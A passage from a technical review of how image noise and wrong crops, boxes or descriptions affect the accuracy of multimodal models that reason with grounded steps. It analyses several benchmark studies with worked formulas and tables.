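Xu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the intermediate step, arguing that noise moves the box and the error carries through to the answer. They show in a plot, without a correlation coefficient, that larger falls in IoU came with larger relative drops in accuracy.

This correlation is weak evidence that bad boxes cause wrong answers, because the severity of the noise affects both. Heavy blur makes the price on a receipt harder both to find and to read, so IoU and accuracy would fall together even in a model that did not use its crops. The correlation would be stronger evidence if it held among images with the same kind and severity of noise, because differences in noise could not then explain it. Even then, differences between the images themselves could, since some are harder than others for both localisation and reading.

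The second analysis concerns attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. Xu and colleagues summarised how spread out these weights were by their entropy:

H = −Σ aᵢ log₂ aᵢ

where aᵢ is the share of attention on part i. If a model divides its attention equally among four parts of an image, the entropy is 2 bits. If it puts 85% on one part and 5% on each of the others, the entropy is about 0.85 bits. On noisy images, attention had lower entropy with crops than without them. Xu and colleagues argue that this concentration reduces distraction from irrelevant parts of the image, and that it explains why accuracy is higher with crops.

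That may be right, but the measurement shows only that attention was concentrated. A model can concentrate just as tightly on the wrong box. Concentrated attention could therefore also explain the larger relative drop. Showing that concentration improves accuracy would require an experiment that changes only the attention.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues supplied more image regions using Grounding DINO, a separate model that finds the parts of an image matching a written description. They gave it the image and the question, kept every box with a confidence above a threshold (usually 0.4), and added the resulting crops to the multimodal model's input. They report that accuracy rose by about 6% on average. The largest gains were on documents, often above 10% under pixelation, elastic distortion and low contrast.

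They interpret this as greater robustness, but the comparison doesn't include clean images. If the extra regions help just as much on clean images, they improve the model in general and hardly change its sensitivity to noise. For instance, suppose accuracy with a single crop is 76% on clean images and 69% on noisy ones, and the extra regions add 6 points to both. The relative drop in accuracy from noise would go from 9.2% to 8.5%.

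The study also needed a control with the same number of random crops. Extra crops give a model more magnified views of the image, and some will contain the evidence by luck. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of searching for small details in crowded scenes, tested random crops on clean images. When they replaced the crops the models requested, GPT-5.4 scored 23.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.7%. Both scores were lower than with the requested crops but higher than with no crops. Part of the gain from Grounding DINO might likewise come from having more crops of any kind.

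Xu and colleagues write that the remedy's extra crops came from the "original image", but they don't specify whether this means the clean image or the noisy one. If Grounding DINO's crops came from the clean image, the model received evidence that nobody would have in practice.

### A blur test of a model that writes coordinates

AdaVaR, a model with two separate ways of reasoning, would allow a cleaner comparison. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts*, trained it to reason either in words alone or with box coordinates written into its text. It never crops the image. AdaVaR begins each answer with a marker for the mode it has chosen, and a researcher can force either mode by supplying the marker. On clean images, the three-billion-parameter version scored 76.4% with coordinates and 58.6% with words alone on V*, the visual search benchmark. On MathVista, a mathematics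 benchmark, it scored 66.1% with coordinates and 68.1% with words alone.

Li and colleagues then blurred the images and let the model choose its own mode. Its average accuracy over eight benchmarks fell from 50.8% to 50.5%. This blur also had little effect on accuracy on two benchmarks where the model grounded its steps with coordinates for nearly every question. On V*, where it chose coordinates 99% of the time, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 75.8%, a relative drop of 1.7%. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, accuracy stayed at 88.2%.

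But the blur was very mild. Li and colleagues set its radius to 0.5 to avoid destroying too much of the image, while the mildest defocus blur that Xu and colleagues used has a radius of 3 pixels. The two blurs have different shapes, so their radii aren't strictly comparable, but AdaVaR's test was much easier.

Li and colleagues also didn't blur the images for the baseline models. They conclude that AdaVaR keeps a clear advantage over the baselines even with noise. Since only AdaVaR received blurred images, the comparison if anything understates its advantage in accuracy. But it doesn't show whether coordinates make a model more or less sensitive to noise than words do. Testing that would require blurring the images and forcing the model to use each mode in turn.

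The model chose the grounded mode somewhat less often when the images were blurred. The share of answers with coordinates fell from 51% to 45% on MMStar, a set of varied questions about images, and from 59% to 54% on a test of spatial reasoning. A model that can skip grounding when the image is poor could partly protect its accuracy, but these results don't show that the changes in mode helped.

### Do written steps by themselves amplify noise?

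Xu and colleagues compared answering with crops to answering directly. Crops gave a model both an extra visual input and an extra step where it could go wrong. Tests of textual chain of thought help separate these two differences because they add steps without adding crops. If longer reasoning always amplified noise, it should do so in these tests too.

The most useful results come from OCR-Robust, a benchmark of 812 questions about text, charts and tables. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested 18 models on it under glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, colour shift and snow, each at three severities. They measured retention, which is accuracy on the corrupted images divided by accuracy on the clean ones. Average retention is the mean over all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, with any ratio above 1 counted as 1. Worst-case retention uses only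 the combination with the lowest accuracy.

The experiment compared two prompts on three open models, one asking for only the answer and the other asking for written reasoning. The table gives the change from the first prompt to the second.

| Model | Questions | Clean accuracy | Average retention | Worst-case retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Text and documents | 54.2% → 79.3% | 0.903 → 0.965 | 0.770 → 0.874 |
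| Qwen3-VL-4B | Text and documents | 49.8% → 79.7% | 0.927 → 0.942 | 0.788 → 0.814 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Text and documents | 57.3% → 74.7% | 0.941 → 0.929 | 0.835 → 0.861 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Charts, geometry and tables | 49.4% → 76.1% | 0.921 → 0.893 | 0.632 → 0.594 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Charts, geometry and tables | 49.7% → 70.9% | 0.841 → 0.910 | 0.555 → 0.624 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Charts, geometry and tables | 56.7% → 61.8% | 0.892 → 0.893 | 0.631 → 0.652 |

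Cheng and colleagues emphasise that written reasoning doesn't reliably prevent the worst failures, and the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on charts and tables support this. But average retention rose in four of the six comparisons, and worst-case retention rose in five. These models usually became both more accurate and less sensitive to image corruption.

This is a little more impressive after accounting for guessing. GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the questions correctly without the image, and many of these were mathematics problems with all the numbers in the question. If the three open models have similar blind accuracy, then by the formula above retention should have fallen slightly as clean accuracy rose, but in most cases it increased.

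OCR-Robust tests only verbal reasoning steps, since it has no condition with boxes or crops. Many of its questions also need arithmetic, so a prompt that forbids any working puts direct answering at a disadvantage. The results show that extra steps don't necessarily make a model more fragile, at least when the steps also help it calculate.

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) instead compared models trained to write long chains of reasoning with the base models they came from. Five of the six reasoning models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the sixth was the "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B. Under conventional corruptions on six general benchmarks, the original Qwen2.5-VL kept 84.5% of its performance on clean images, and its five reasoning versions kept between 81.6% and 84.9%. Qwen3-VL kept 86.3% without long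 reasoning and 83.4% with it.

Sun and colleagues also made a matched comparison, which Xu and colleagues' totals don't allow. For each pair of base and reasoning models, they took the questions that both had answered correctly on clean images, at least 10,000 per pair, and checked which answers stayed correct on the corrupted images. Using the same questions for both models keeps differences in question difficulty from skewing the comparison. On average, the base model kept 1.9 percentage points more of its correct answers. The largest difference was 5.8 points, for R1-OneVision, while two of the reasoning models did slightly better than their base. The two models in a pair agreed 91.1% of the time on whether an answer stayed correct. Most of the sensitivity therefore seems to come from the base model, with a small extra loss in some of the models that reason at length.

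Two narrower tests also found small effects. In *SpaceDG* (2026), a benchmark of spatial questions on degraded images, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored 48.8% without a chain of thought and 47.0% with one. The prompt required the model to name the type of damage first, so this isn't quite a test of ordinary reasoning. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a test of DeepThinkVLA, a robot-control model that can run with or without written reasoning. Gaussian noise reduced its success rate by 0.3 points with reasoning and 1.5 points without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

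Together, these tests make it unlikely that more steps alone explain a gap as large as the one on TextCaps. If grounded steps do add sensitivity to noise, the more likely sources are the choice of box and the second reading of damaged pixels.

### Noise tests on current models

Some newer models lose little accuracy when images are noisy. *Geometric Parrots* (October 2026) tested models on spatial and physical reasoning questions, using images with Gaussian noise. At the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 40 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, Claude Opus 5 lost 6.1 percentage points and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.1. Two models did slightly better with the noise. The highest level lies between the second and third of the five Gaussian severities that Xu and colleagues used.

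Grain may be an easy test, though. To choose corruptions for their benchmark, Cheng and colleagues compared 18 candidates on six models, matched so that the damaged images looked about equally different from the originals. Gaussian noise, a form of grain, reduced accuracy by 11.9% on average, compared with 44.5% for glass blur and only 4.4% for low contrast. An average over many corruptions therefore depends heavily on which ones it includes.

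Stronger blur can still lower success rates substantially. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) tested whether models could work out how to operate appliances from images. A blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels reduced Gemini-3-Flash's success rate from 55.0% to 38.5%, and that of an older model, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Vision-Pro, from 16.3% to 10.2%. Gemini lost more percentage points, but its relative drop was smaller (30% compared with 38%). On OCR-Robust, which has different tasks and milder image damage, Gemini-3-Flash kept about 98% of its accuracy on average.

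None of these three tests compares the same model with and without grounded steps. *VisualNeedle* comes closer because it includes a condition that damages only the crops. GPT-5.4 scored 31.2% with normal crops, 11.3% with blurred crops and 8.3% with black crops. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.0%, 14.0% and 12.0% in the same conditions. Blurring the crops removed nearly all the benefit of their content, which suggests that current models can depend on crops far more than VisCoT did in most of Xu and colleagues' tests.

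However, the models in *VisualNeedle* still had a clean overview of the image, unlike in ordinary use. They could use it to choose the right box, and answering directly from it involved no noise. The benchmark therefore shows how much accuracy a model can lose when its crops are bad, but not whether it would do better to answer directly when the whole image is damaged.

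## How a wrong region or a wrong description spreads to the answer

Noise can lead a model to crop the wrong line of a receipt, or to write 8.80 when the receipt shows 3.80. Either mistake can make the answer wrong even if the rest of the reasoning is sound. A simple formula gives the effect of a wrong region on the answer. The effect of a wrong description is harder to isolate, and most of the evidence comes from models that reason only in words.

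### The cost of a wrong region

Let L be the probability that a model chooses the right region, a its accuracy when it does, and b its accuracy when it doesn't. Usually b is well above zero, because the model still has the whole image and can also guess. Overall accuracy is

A = La + (1 − L)b

Noise can lower all three quantities. If L′, a′ and b′ are their values under noise, the loss in accuracy is

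A − A′ = L(a − a′) + (1 − L)(b − b′) + (L − L′)(a′ − b′)

The terms with L and 1 − L are the loss from poorer reading, which would occur even if the model chose regions as well as it does on clean images. The last term is the extra loss from worse localisation. It equals the fall in the chance of choosing the right region, multiplied by how much choosing the right region improves accuracy.

The numbers in this table are invented.

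| | L | a | b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 81.0% |
| Noisy image | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 67.2% |
| Noisy image, with the region chosen from the clean image | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 74.4% |

Noise lowers this model's score by 13.8 points. Keeping the region choice from the clean image recovers 7.2 of them, so localisation accounts for slightly more than half of the loss and reading for the other 6.6 points. The split depends a little on the order of the calculation. With a − b in place of a′ − b′, localisation accounts for 8.0 points, because choosing the right region adds 40 points on a clean image and 36 on a noisy one.

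The extra term is zero if noise doesn't affect the choice of region. It is also zero if choosing the right region doesn't help the model answer correctly, as would be the case for a model whose answers don't depend on its crops.

A model that answers directly must also find the price among its visual tokens, although it doesn't report the location. Grounded steps add sensitivity only if choosing a box under noise causes more errors than this unreported search does. The formula alone can't establish this, but it is plausible because a model answering directly can compare two candidate prices, while a tight crop shows only one of them.

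Comparing the questions where a model found the right region with those where it didn't will usually exaggerate a − b, because some images make both finding the region and answering the question harder. Xu and colleagues' correlation between IoU and accuracy has the same problem. In a constructed example where the choice of box has no effect on the answer, half of the images are easy, and the model finds the right region in 95% of them and answers 90% correctly. For the hard half, the figures are 45% and 40%. Accuracy would then be 74% among the attempts with the right region and 44% among the others, a gap of 30 points that comes entirely from difficulty. To measure the effect of the region itself, an experimenter has to choose which region the model gets.

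### Mistakes that carry forward

Many chains have more than one step that depends on the image. If an answer needs six such steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, all six succeed 74% of the time. If noise lowers the success rate of each step to 90%, all six succeed only 53% of the time. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that mistakes are independent and that no later step corrects them.

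How much a mistake affects the answer also depends on what the next step does with it. *HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 that had to add up the dots on several ladybirds. It counted one dot too many on three of them, then added the counts correctly. The addition neither enlarged nor reduced the errors, so the total was three too high, at 22 instead of 19.

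One training question that Wang and colleagues wrote is much less tolerant of errors. The model has to count the letters in part of a web address, find the slice of a chart whose percentage equals that number, and compare the slice's colour with that of a book. A model that miscounts by one letter will look for the wrong slice, and its later readings will concern the wrong object even if the image is clear. In the formula, a misreading in one step lowers L in the next.

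### When a description replaces the image

Once a model has written "the coffee cost 8.80", later steps can rely on that description instead of the visual tokens. In the extreme case, the answer depends on the image only through the description, so later reasoning can't recover a detail that the description omitted.

*Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this extreme case. Four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL described the images in ViRL39K, a set of visual reasoning questions, and a text-only model answered the questions from the descriptions. Its accuracy was 66.1% when the three-billion-parameter model wrote the descriptions, 70.4% with the seven-billion-parameter model, and 75.1% and 75.3% with the two largest.

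The text-only model and the questions stayed the same, so the descriptions must have caused the difference. But the descriptions may have differed in more than accuracy. In Tu and colleagues' general setup, the captioning model also receives the question, so a larger captioning model could include part of the solution in its description. A multimodal model, unlike the text-only one, can still consult the image after describing it.

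Whether reasoning in words helps depends on the task. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answering with textual chains of thought in 14 models, using clean images. On average, the chains improved performance by 6.1% in mathematics and 2.9% in science, but reduced it by 4.8% in object counting and 4.6% in visual grounding, which tests whether a model can locate what a phrase describes. Only the prompt changed, so these are effects of asking for a chain. The grounding result also suggests that reasoning in words before choosing a box could lower L even without image noise.

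### Written reasoning about medical images

*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, from March 2026, connects written reasoning with image damage more directly. It compared written reasoning chains with direct answering in seven models, using five sets of questions about medical images. The models did not crop the images or choose boxes, so the comparison did not test grounded steps. The table shows average accuracy over the five sets.

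| Model | Direct answering | Textual chain | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-Fast | 58.4% | 57.0% | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 59.1% | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 46.2% | −4.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2% | 58.2% | −5.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.1% | 67.0% | −5.1 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.4% | 61.9% | −8.5 |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.4% | 62.1% | −14.3 |

Reasoning chains did worse than direct answers in 34 of the 35 pairings of a model with a set of medical questions, and the exception was a near tie. But on five general benchmarks, chains improved Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy. The study's explanation for the difference is that the signs of disease in a scan are subtle, so the model describes them badly and then reasons from the bad description. That fits the results, but medical questions may also need less reasoning. The direct prompt also asked for a single word or phrase,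 which may have suited the scoring of open-ended questions better.

The blur test used Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B on OmniMedVQA, one of the five datasets. As the blur increased, accuracy fell sharply when the models wrote a chain of reasoning and more gradually when they didn't. The experimenters controlled the blur, so it clearly caused both declines, but why accuracy fell more with the chain is less clear. The study proposes that a mistaken description misled the later steps. That could be right, but a test without usable images suggests another possible explanation.

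In that test, the experimenters removed the image or replaced it with a black one. Accuracy again fell further with chain-of-thought reasoning than with direct answering. Chain-of-thought accuracy had generally been lower already on clean medical images, so the gap must have widened. A black image contains nothing to misread, although a model can still invent details. The simplest explanation is that models guess better from the question alone when they answer directly. Given a black image, a model that writes out its reasoning may answer that there isn't enough information, while one limited to a single word may guess "yes" and be right. This difference in guessing could also explain much of the gap under heavy blur.

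The most informative test used SLAKE, the only one of the five datasets with boxes around the relevant regions. The experimenters wrote the correct box's coordinates into the prompt. The model received no crop and did not choose the region itself. For InternVL3-8B, the box added 4.3 points to direct answering and 7.0 to chain-of-thought answering. For Lingshu-7B, the gains were 2.1 and 7.0 points. Hulu-Med-7B gained nothing when answering directly and 9.1 points with chain-of-thought.

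The box improved accuracy more when the models used a reasoning chain than when they answered directly. The models made more errors with the chain to begin with, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the box also eliminated a larger share of those errors. With the chain, it eliminated 22% of InternVL3's errors and 29% of Lingshu's, compared with 17% and 12% in direct answering.

This is good evidence that knowing where to look improves answers, and that it matters more when a model reasons in words. But it doesn't determine a − b. If a correct box raises L to 1, accuracy rises by (1 − L)(a − b), where L is the value without the box. A gain of 7 points could mean that the model had used the wrong region 20% of the time and the right one adds 35 points, or that it had used the wrong region 35% of the time and the right one adds 20.

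The experimenters also supplied image descriptions from an expert-level model. The descriptions raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 10.1 points in direct answering and 15.1 points with the chain. The next table shows accuracy on SLAKE with no help and with both a box and a description.

| Model | Direct, no help | Chain, no help | Direct, with both | Chain, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9% | 66.2% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
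| InternVL3-8B | 74.0% | 68.7% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0% | 75.8% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4% | 63.2% | 88.5% | 77.9% |

The study counts the first three models as cases where the chain regained its advantage, but a lead of 0.1 or 0.2 points is effectively a tie. An expert description may also nearly state the answer, leaving the model little to see or work out.

When the experimenters supplied incorrect boxes and incorrect descriptions together, accuracy with the chain fell severely. Because they changed both at once, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the wrong box. The false description could have caused most of it. They also didn't test the boxes on blurred scans, so the study shows that the right region helps on clean scans, but not that noise makes a model choose the wrong one.

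### How often perception is to blame

Several groups have classified models' wrong answers by cause, and they attribute most of them to perception. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to classify the errors of Vision-R1, an open reasoning model, on four benchmarks. GPT-5 attributed 55% of the errors to perception, 33% to logic and the rest to missing or false knowledge. Tu and colleagues attribute 51.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on MathVista to perception.

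*Addressing Overthinking in Large Vision-Language Models via Gated Perception-Reasoning Optimization* (Diao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen2.5-VL on about 790,000 questions and used GPT-4 to classify the failures. Perception errors were more than twice as common as reasoning errors. For *HopChain*, human annotators examined wrong answers from a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, taking 20 from each of 24 benchmarks, and perception errors were again the largest group. Jin and colleagues report that over 80% of errors on logic tasks came from faulty reasoning about visual information, but this category is broader than perception errors because it includes cases where a model identifies a pattern correctly and still draws the wrong conclusion from it.

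The agreement between human and model judges makes the general pattern fairly convincing. But the counts don't establish that misreadings cause wrong answers, because a judge who finds a misreading in a chain doesn't know whether the model would have answered correctly without it. The images also weren't deliberately damaged, so we can infer little from the counts about how the shares would change under noise.

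Tian and colleagues interrupted the reasoning chain and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy on MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, rose at first and then fell more than two points from its peak as the reasoning continued. Some misreadings therefore seem to appear, or begin to determine the answer, late in the chain.

Tian and colleagues also counted the final errors that the model would have avoided by answering earlier. They report these as 32.35% of perception errors in one place and as "the majority" in another. The two statements agree if 32.35% is a share of all errors, which would be 59% of perception errors. Either way, the measure is generous, as they acknowledge, because they count an error as avoidable if the model was right at any earlier stopping point. If the model had a 20% chance of guessing correctly at each of four independent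 stopping points, 59% of errors would count as avoidable.

### Does the model stop using the image?

A popular explanation for late misreadings is that a model gradually stops using the image as its text grows. Tian and colleagues found that the share of Vision-R1's attention on the visual tokens fell almost to zero during one mathematics problem. Jin and colleagues found a similar decline in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking. They also had GPT-4.1 label passages in models' outputs that cast doubt on the models' own work. Doubts about the reasoning were most common in the middle of the chain, while doubts about what was in the image became steadily rarer.

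These trends don't show that declining attention to the image causes mistakes. A model may attend to the image less because it has already extracted the relevant information. In *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 178 correct and 322 incorrect reasoning chains from Qwen3-VL-2B. Attention to the image followed much the same course in both groups.

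Another measure did. At each point in a chain, Gong and colleagues compared the model's predictions for the next piece of text with and without the image:

S = D(p(next | text so far, image) ‖ p(next | text so far))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows the more they differ. S fell towards zero faster in the incorrect chains. This correlation may not be causal, since an easy image could produce both a high S and a right answer.

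Gong and colleagues also measured how much the predictions changed when they added Gaussian noise to the image but kept the text the same. The change was slightly larger in correct chains than in incorrect ones (0.0292 against 0.0258). This small difference fits the idea that a model that relies more on the image is affected more when the image gets worse.

Interventions give more direct evidence. Tian and colleagues reinserted the image at four points in the chain, which raised final accuracy by about 1.5%. Inserting sentences such as "I need to see the image" also helped, but less. Fading therefore does some harm, but the gain looks too small to support Tian and colleagues' claim that it is the fundamental cause of the problem. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions wrong and 55% of its errors are perceptual. Perceptual errors then lower its accuracy by 22 points, of which reinserting the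 image recovers at most about 1.5. Either most misreadings occur when the model first processes the image, or processing it again through the same encoder tends to repeat them.

Gong and colleagues tried the opposite intervention by blocking the model's access to the image at a single point in the chain, then restoring it immediately and letting the model finish. They chose points where the model's next-word prediction was uncertain, which often fell on words such as "examine" or "instead", and compared them with control points at similar positions. They used 100 mathematics problems with all the information in the image and 100 with most of it in the text.

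| Location of the information | No blocking | Blocked at an uncertain point | Blocked at a control point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 24.0% | 18.6% | 20.8% |
| Mostly text | 34.0% | 31.5% | 31.0% |

This comes close to demonstrating error propagation, since a brief loss of the image lowered accuracy even though the image was available again in later steps. But the evidence that uncertain points matter more is thin. The extra loss on image problems was 2.2 percentage points, and with 100 questions, an accuracy near 20% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Using the same questions in each condition reduces the uncertainty, but probably not enough to establish such a small difference.

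A model can detect that an image is poor and still answer. When Jin and colleagues covered the important details with mosaics, the models expressed more doubt about the image and their reasoning but seldom declined to answer. In one example, OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on the mosaic, found nothing legible and declined. Although this is a single case, it shows how a grounded step can reveal that the evidence is missing.

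### Inserting a false description

If written mistakes mislead a model, inserting one should change its answer. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, a study from Apple, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried this with basic visual questions, mostly about counting and spatial relations. They tested five open reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including ViGoRL-Spatial, which ties its reasoning steps to image coordinates.

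The experimenters added a false caption to the question in one condition, and in another they made the model continue a chain of thought that began with a false statement. In an example from the *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, the question is how many chairs are in a picture, and the inserted reasoning includes the claim that the image shows five. For most questions, the experimenters picked the false answer at random from the wrong options, so the loss of accuracy is an effect of the text.

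Both kinds of false text reduced accuracy substantially. False reasoning brought the probability that VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 gave to the correct option close to zero. Adding "but I think" after the false reasoning restored much of that probability, so the models still had the visual information but weren't using it. When allowed to answer "I'm not sure", they rarely did, and accuracy usually fell slightly. Closed models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more resistant. They often detected the conflict with the image but didn't always resolve it well, and one model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit a false caption.

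ViGoRL-Spatial also held up fairly well, but so did SpaceR, which doesn't use such grounded steps. Coordinates may therefore not be the reason. When Zhao and colleagues replaced ViGoRL-Spatial's reasoning with a short filler sentence, its accuracy rose on all five main benchmarks, by 1.0 to 5.2 points. The images were clean and the questions simple, so the steps may have had little to add, but they evidently introduced some errors.

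A false statement in the reasoning harms the answer only to the extent that the answer depends on the written text. Many of the correct answers given after false reasoning contradicted that reasoning. The most accurate models under this test were also the least consistent, which suggests that they partly bypassed what they had written.

Models seem less able to disregard a false chain of thought than a false caption. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on ordinary questions mixed with questions that included true or false captions and reasoning. Afterwards, the model was nearly as accurate with a false caption as without one, but its accuracy with false reasoning improved much less. They suggest that training conditions models to continue any chain of thought they have begun. If so, a model's own misreading could be harder to overcome than a mistake in the prompt.

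Inserting false text only imperfectly simulates a real misreading, because a clear image can contradict the text, as when the text says there are five chairs and the picture shows three. When grain makes a 3 look like an 8, the image is consistent with the mistake.

Another result suggests that false text could do more damage when images are noisy. For each question, Zhao and colleagues recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct option under the ordinary prompt. They then tested how well this probability predicted which questions the model would still get right after false reasoning, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.945 for SpaceR, 0.883 for Video-R1 and 0.805 for ViGoRL-Spatial, but only 0.637 for Vision-R1 and 0.611 for VLAA-Thinker. So in three of the five models, correct answers were much more likely to survive false reasoning when the model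 had been confident in them. This is a correlation, and the difficulty of the questions might explain it. But if confidence itself provides the protection, noise would both make a misdescription more likely and weaken the visual evidence that could have counteracted it.

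## Whether models use the regions they cite

If a crop has no effect on the answer, it can't add noise to the answer or protect the answer from noise. In the formula from the previous section, a − b would be zero. A model's written steps don't show whether a crop affected the answer, because a model can reach 3.80 before it requests a crop of the price, then write that the crop confirms it. Several groups have therefore replaced crops with other images and checked whether the answers changed. Some models depended heavily on their crops and others hardly at all.

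### Replacing every crop

Wang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory ran the most detailed of these tests. They draw the three routes to the answer, described in the first section, as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In the graph, the image and the question affect the model's request for a region, the request determines the crop, and all four have arrows to the answer. Comparing accuracy with and without cropping can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of the crop's content.

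They therefore intervened at three levels: switching cropping off, replacing every crop in an attempt, and replacing a single crop while keeping everything before it fixed. With cropping off, the prompt still asked the model to reason step by step, so the baseline is a textual chain of thought rather than direct answering.

The six models were two sizes of Qwen3-VL and four models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that earn a reward. The table shows results on the 191 questions of V*. A random crop has the same shape as the requested crop but comes from elsewhere in the same image.

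| Model | Cropping off | Normal crops | Random crops | Requests per question, normal → random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 → 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 → 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 → 9.1 |

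DeepEyes requested about one crop per question, and replacing all of them raised its accuracy by 0.5 points, or one question. Thyme's accuracy fell by 1.0 points, but this result isn't comparable because Thyme made only 0.1 requests per question, so there was nothing to replace for about nine questions in ten.

A small net change can also hide larger changes in both directions. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies Thyme and DeepEyesV2, the successor to DeepEyes. On questions where DeepEyesV2 used a tool, it was right only with tools 9.3% of the time and only without them 9.4% of the time. Some of this is probably chance, since any change of prompt alters some answers, but a net effect near zero doesn't prove that the tools did nothing.

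Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models plainly reacted to the replacements. Mini-o3 lost 64.2 points and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 60.7.

### How much of the drop came from the call limit

These large drops overstate how much the answers depended on the crops' content. The models often detected that a crop didn't match their request, so they issued another request and received another random crop. Each attempt allowed at most 12 requests, and running out without giving an answer counted as a failure. Mini-o3 reached the limit in 85% of attempts, Qwen3-VL-8B in 59% and Qwen3-VL-4B in 50%.

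As a control, Wang and colleagues repeated the random-crop test but made the model answer when it reached the limit. The next table breaks down the original drop in percentage points. The last two rows split the remaining drop by comparing accuracy after a forced answer with accuracy when cropping was off.

| | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Mini-o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original drop | 60.7 | 48.2 | 64.2 |
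| Recovered by forcing an answer | 42.6 | 31.4 | 13.0 |
| Remaining drop | 18.1 | 16.8 | 51.2 |
| Lost benefit of cropping | 6.9 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Further loss, below cropping off | 11.2 | 12.4 | 45.7 |

Missing answers explain about 70% of the drop for Qwen3-VL-8B, 65% for Qwen3-VL-4B and only 20% for Mini-o3. Wang and colleagues interpret the rest as a loss of useful visual evidence, but allow that other reactions may have contributed. The last row suggests that those other reactions matter more. If bad crops had only withheld evidence, the models could have used the full image and scored about as well as they did with cropping off, but they scored 11 to 46 points lower. Irrelevant crops may have misled them, or a long record of failed requests may have distracted them from the original image.

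In three runs with random crops and no forced answer, Qwen3-VL-8B scored between 28.8% and 36.1%, and Qwen3-VL-4B between 38.2% and 46.1%. The scores varied, but both models' scores dropped by a large amount in every run.

### Random crops, pure noise and black images

Wang and colleagues also replaced the crops with images of random coloured pixels and with plain black images.

| Model | Random crops | Pure noise | Black images |
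|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.8% | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| Thyme | 82.2% | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 82.7% | 82.2% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 38.2% | 48.7% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.4% | 28.8% | 61.8% |
| Mini-o3 | 23.6% | 20.4% | 13.6% |

They conclude that the Qwen3-VL models detect damage but that plausible-looking crops fool them. This explains why black images did less harm than random crops, but it doesn't fit Qwen3-VL-8B's result with pure noise, which did as much harm as random crops despite looking nothing like a photograph.

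A better explanation is that the models detected all three kinds of damage, but how soon they stopped requesting crops varied. Qwen3-VL-8B reached the call limit in 64% of attempts with pure noise, 59% with random crops and 26% with black images. For both Qwen3-VL models and all three replacements, accuracy and the share of attempts that reached the limit add up to between 87% and 93%, so accuracy was low mainly where the model kept requesting crops. When asked what a glove was made of, for example, Qwen3-VL-8B treated the black crop as a technical fault and answered correctly from the original image.

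Mini-o3 also detected the problem, at least in the example that Wang and colleagues print, but it kept making requests. Black images harmed its performance most, and with them it averaged 9.6 requests per question. In its example, DeepEyes showed no sign of detecting the problem. After receiving pure noise, it wrote that the glove was indeed blue and smooth, and gave the answer it had favoured before the crop.

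### Visual Evidence Gain

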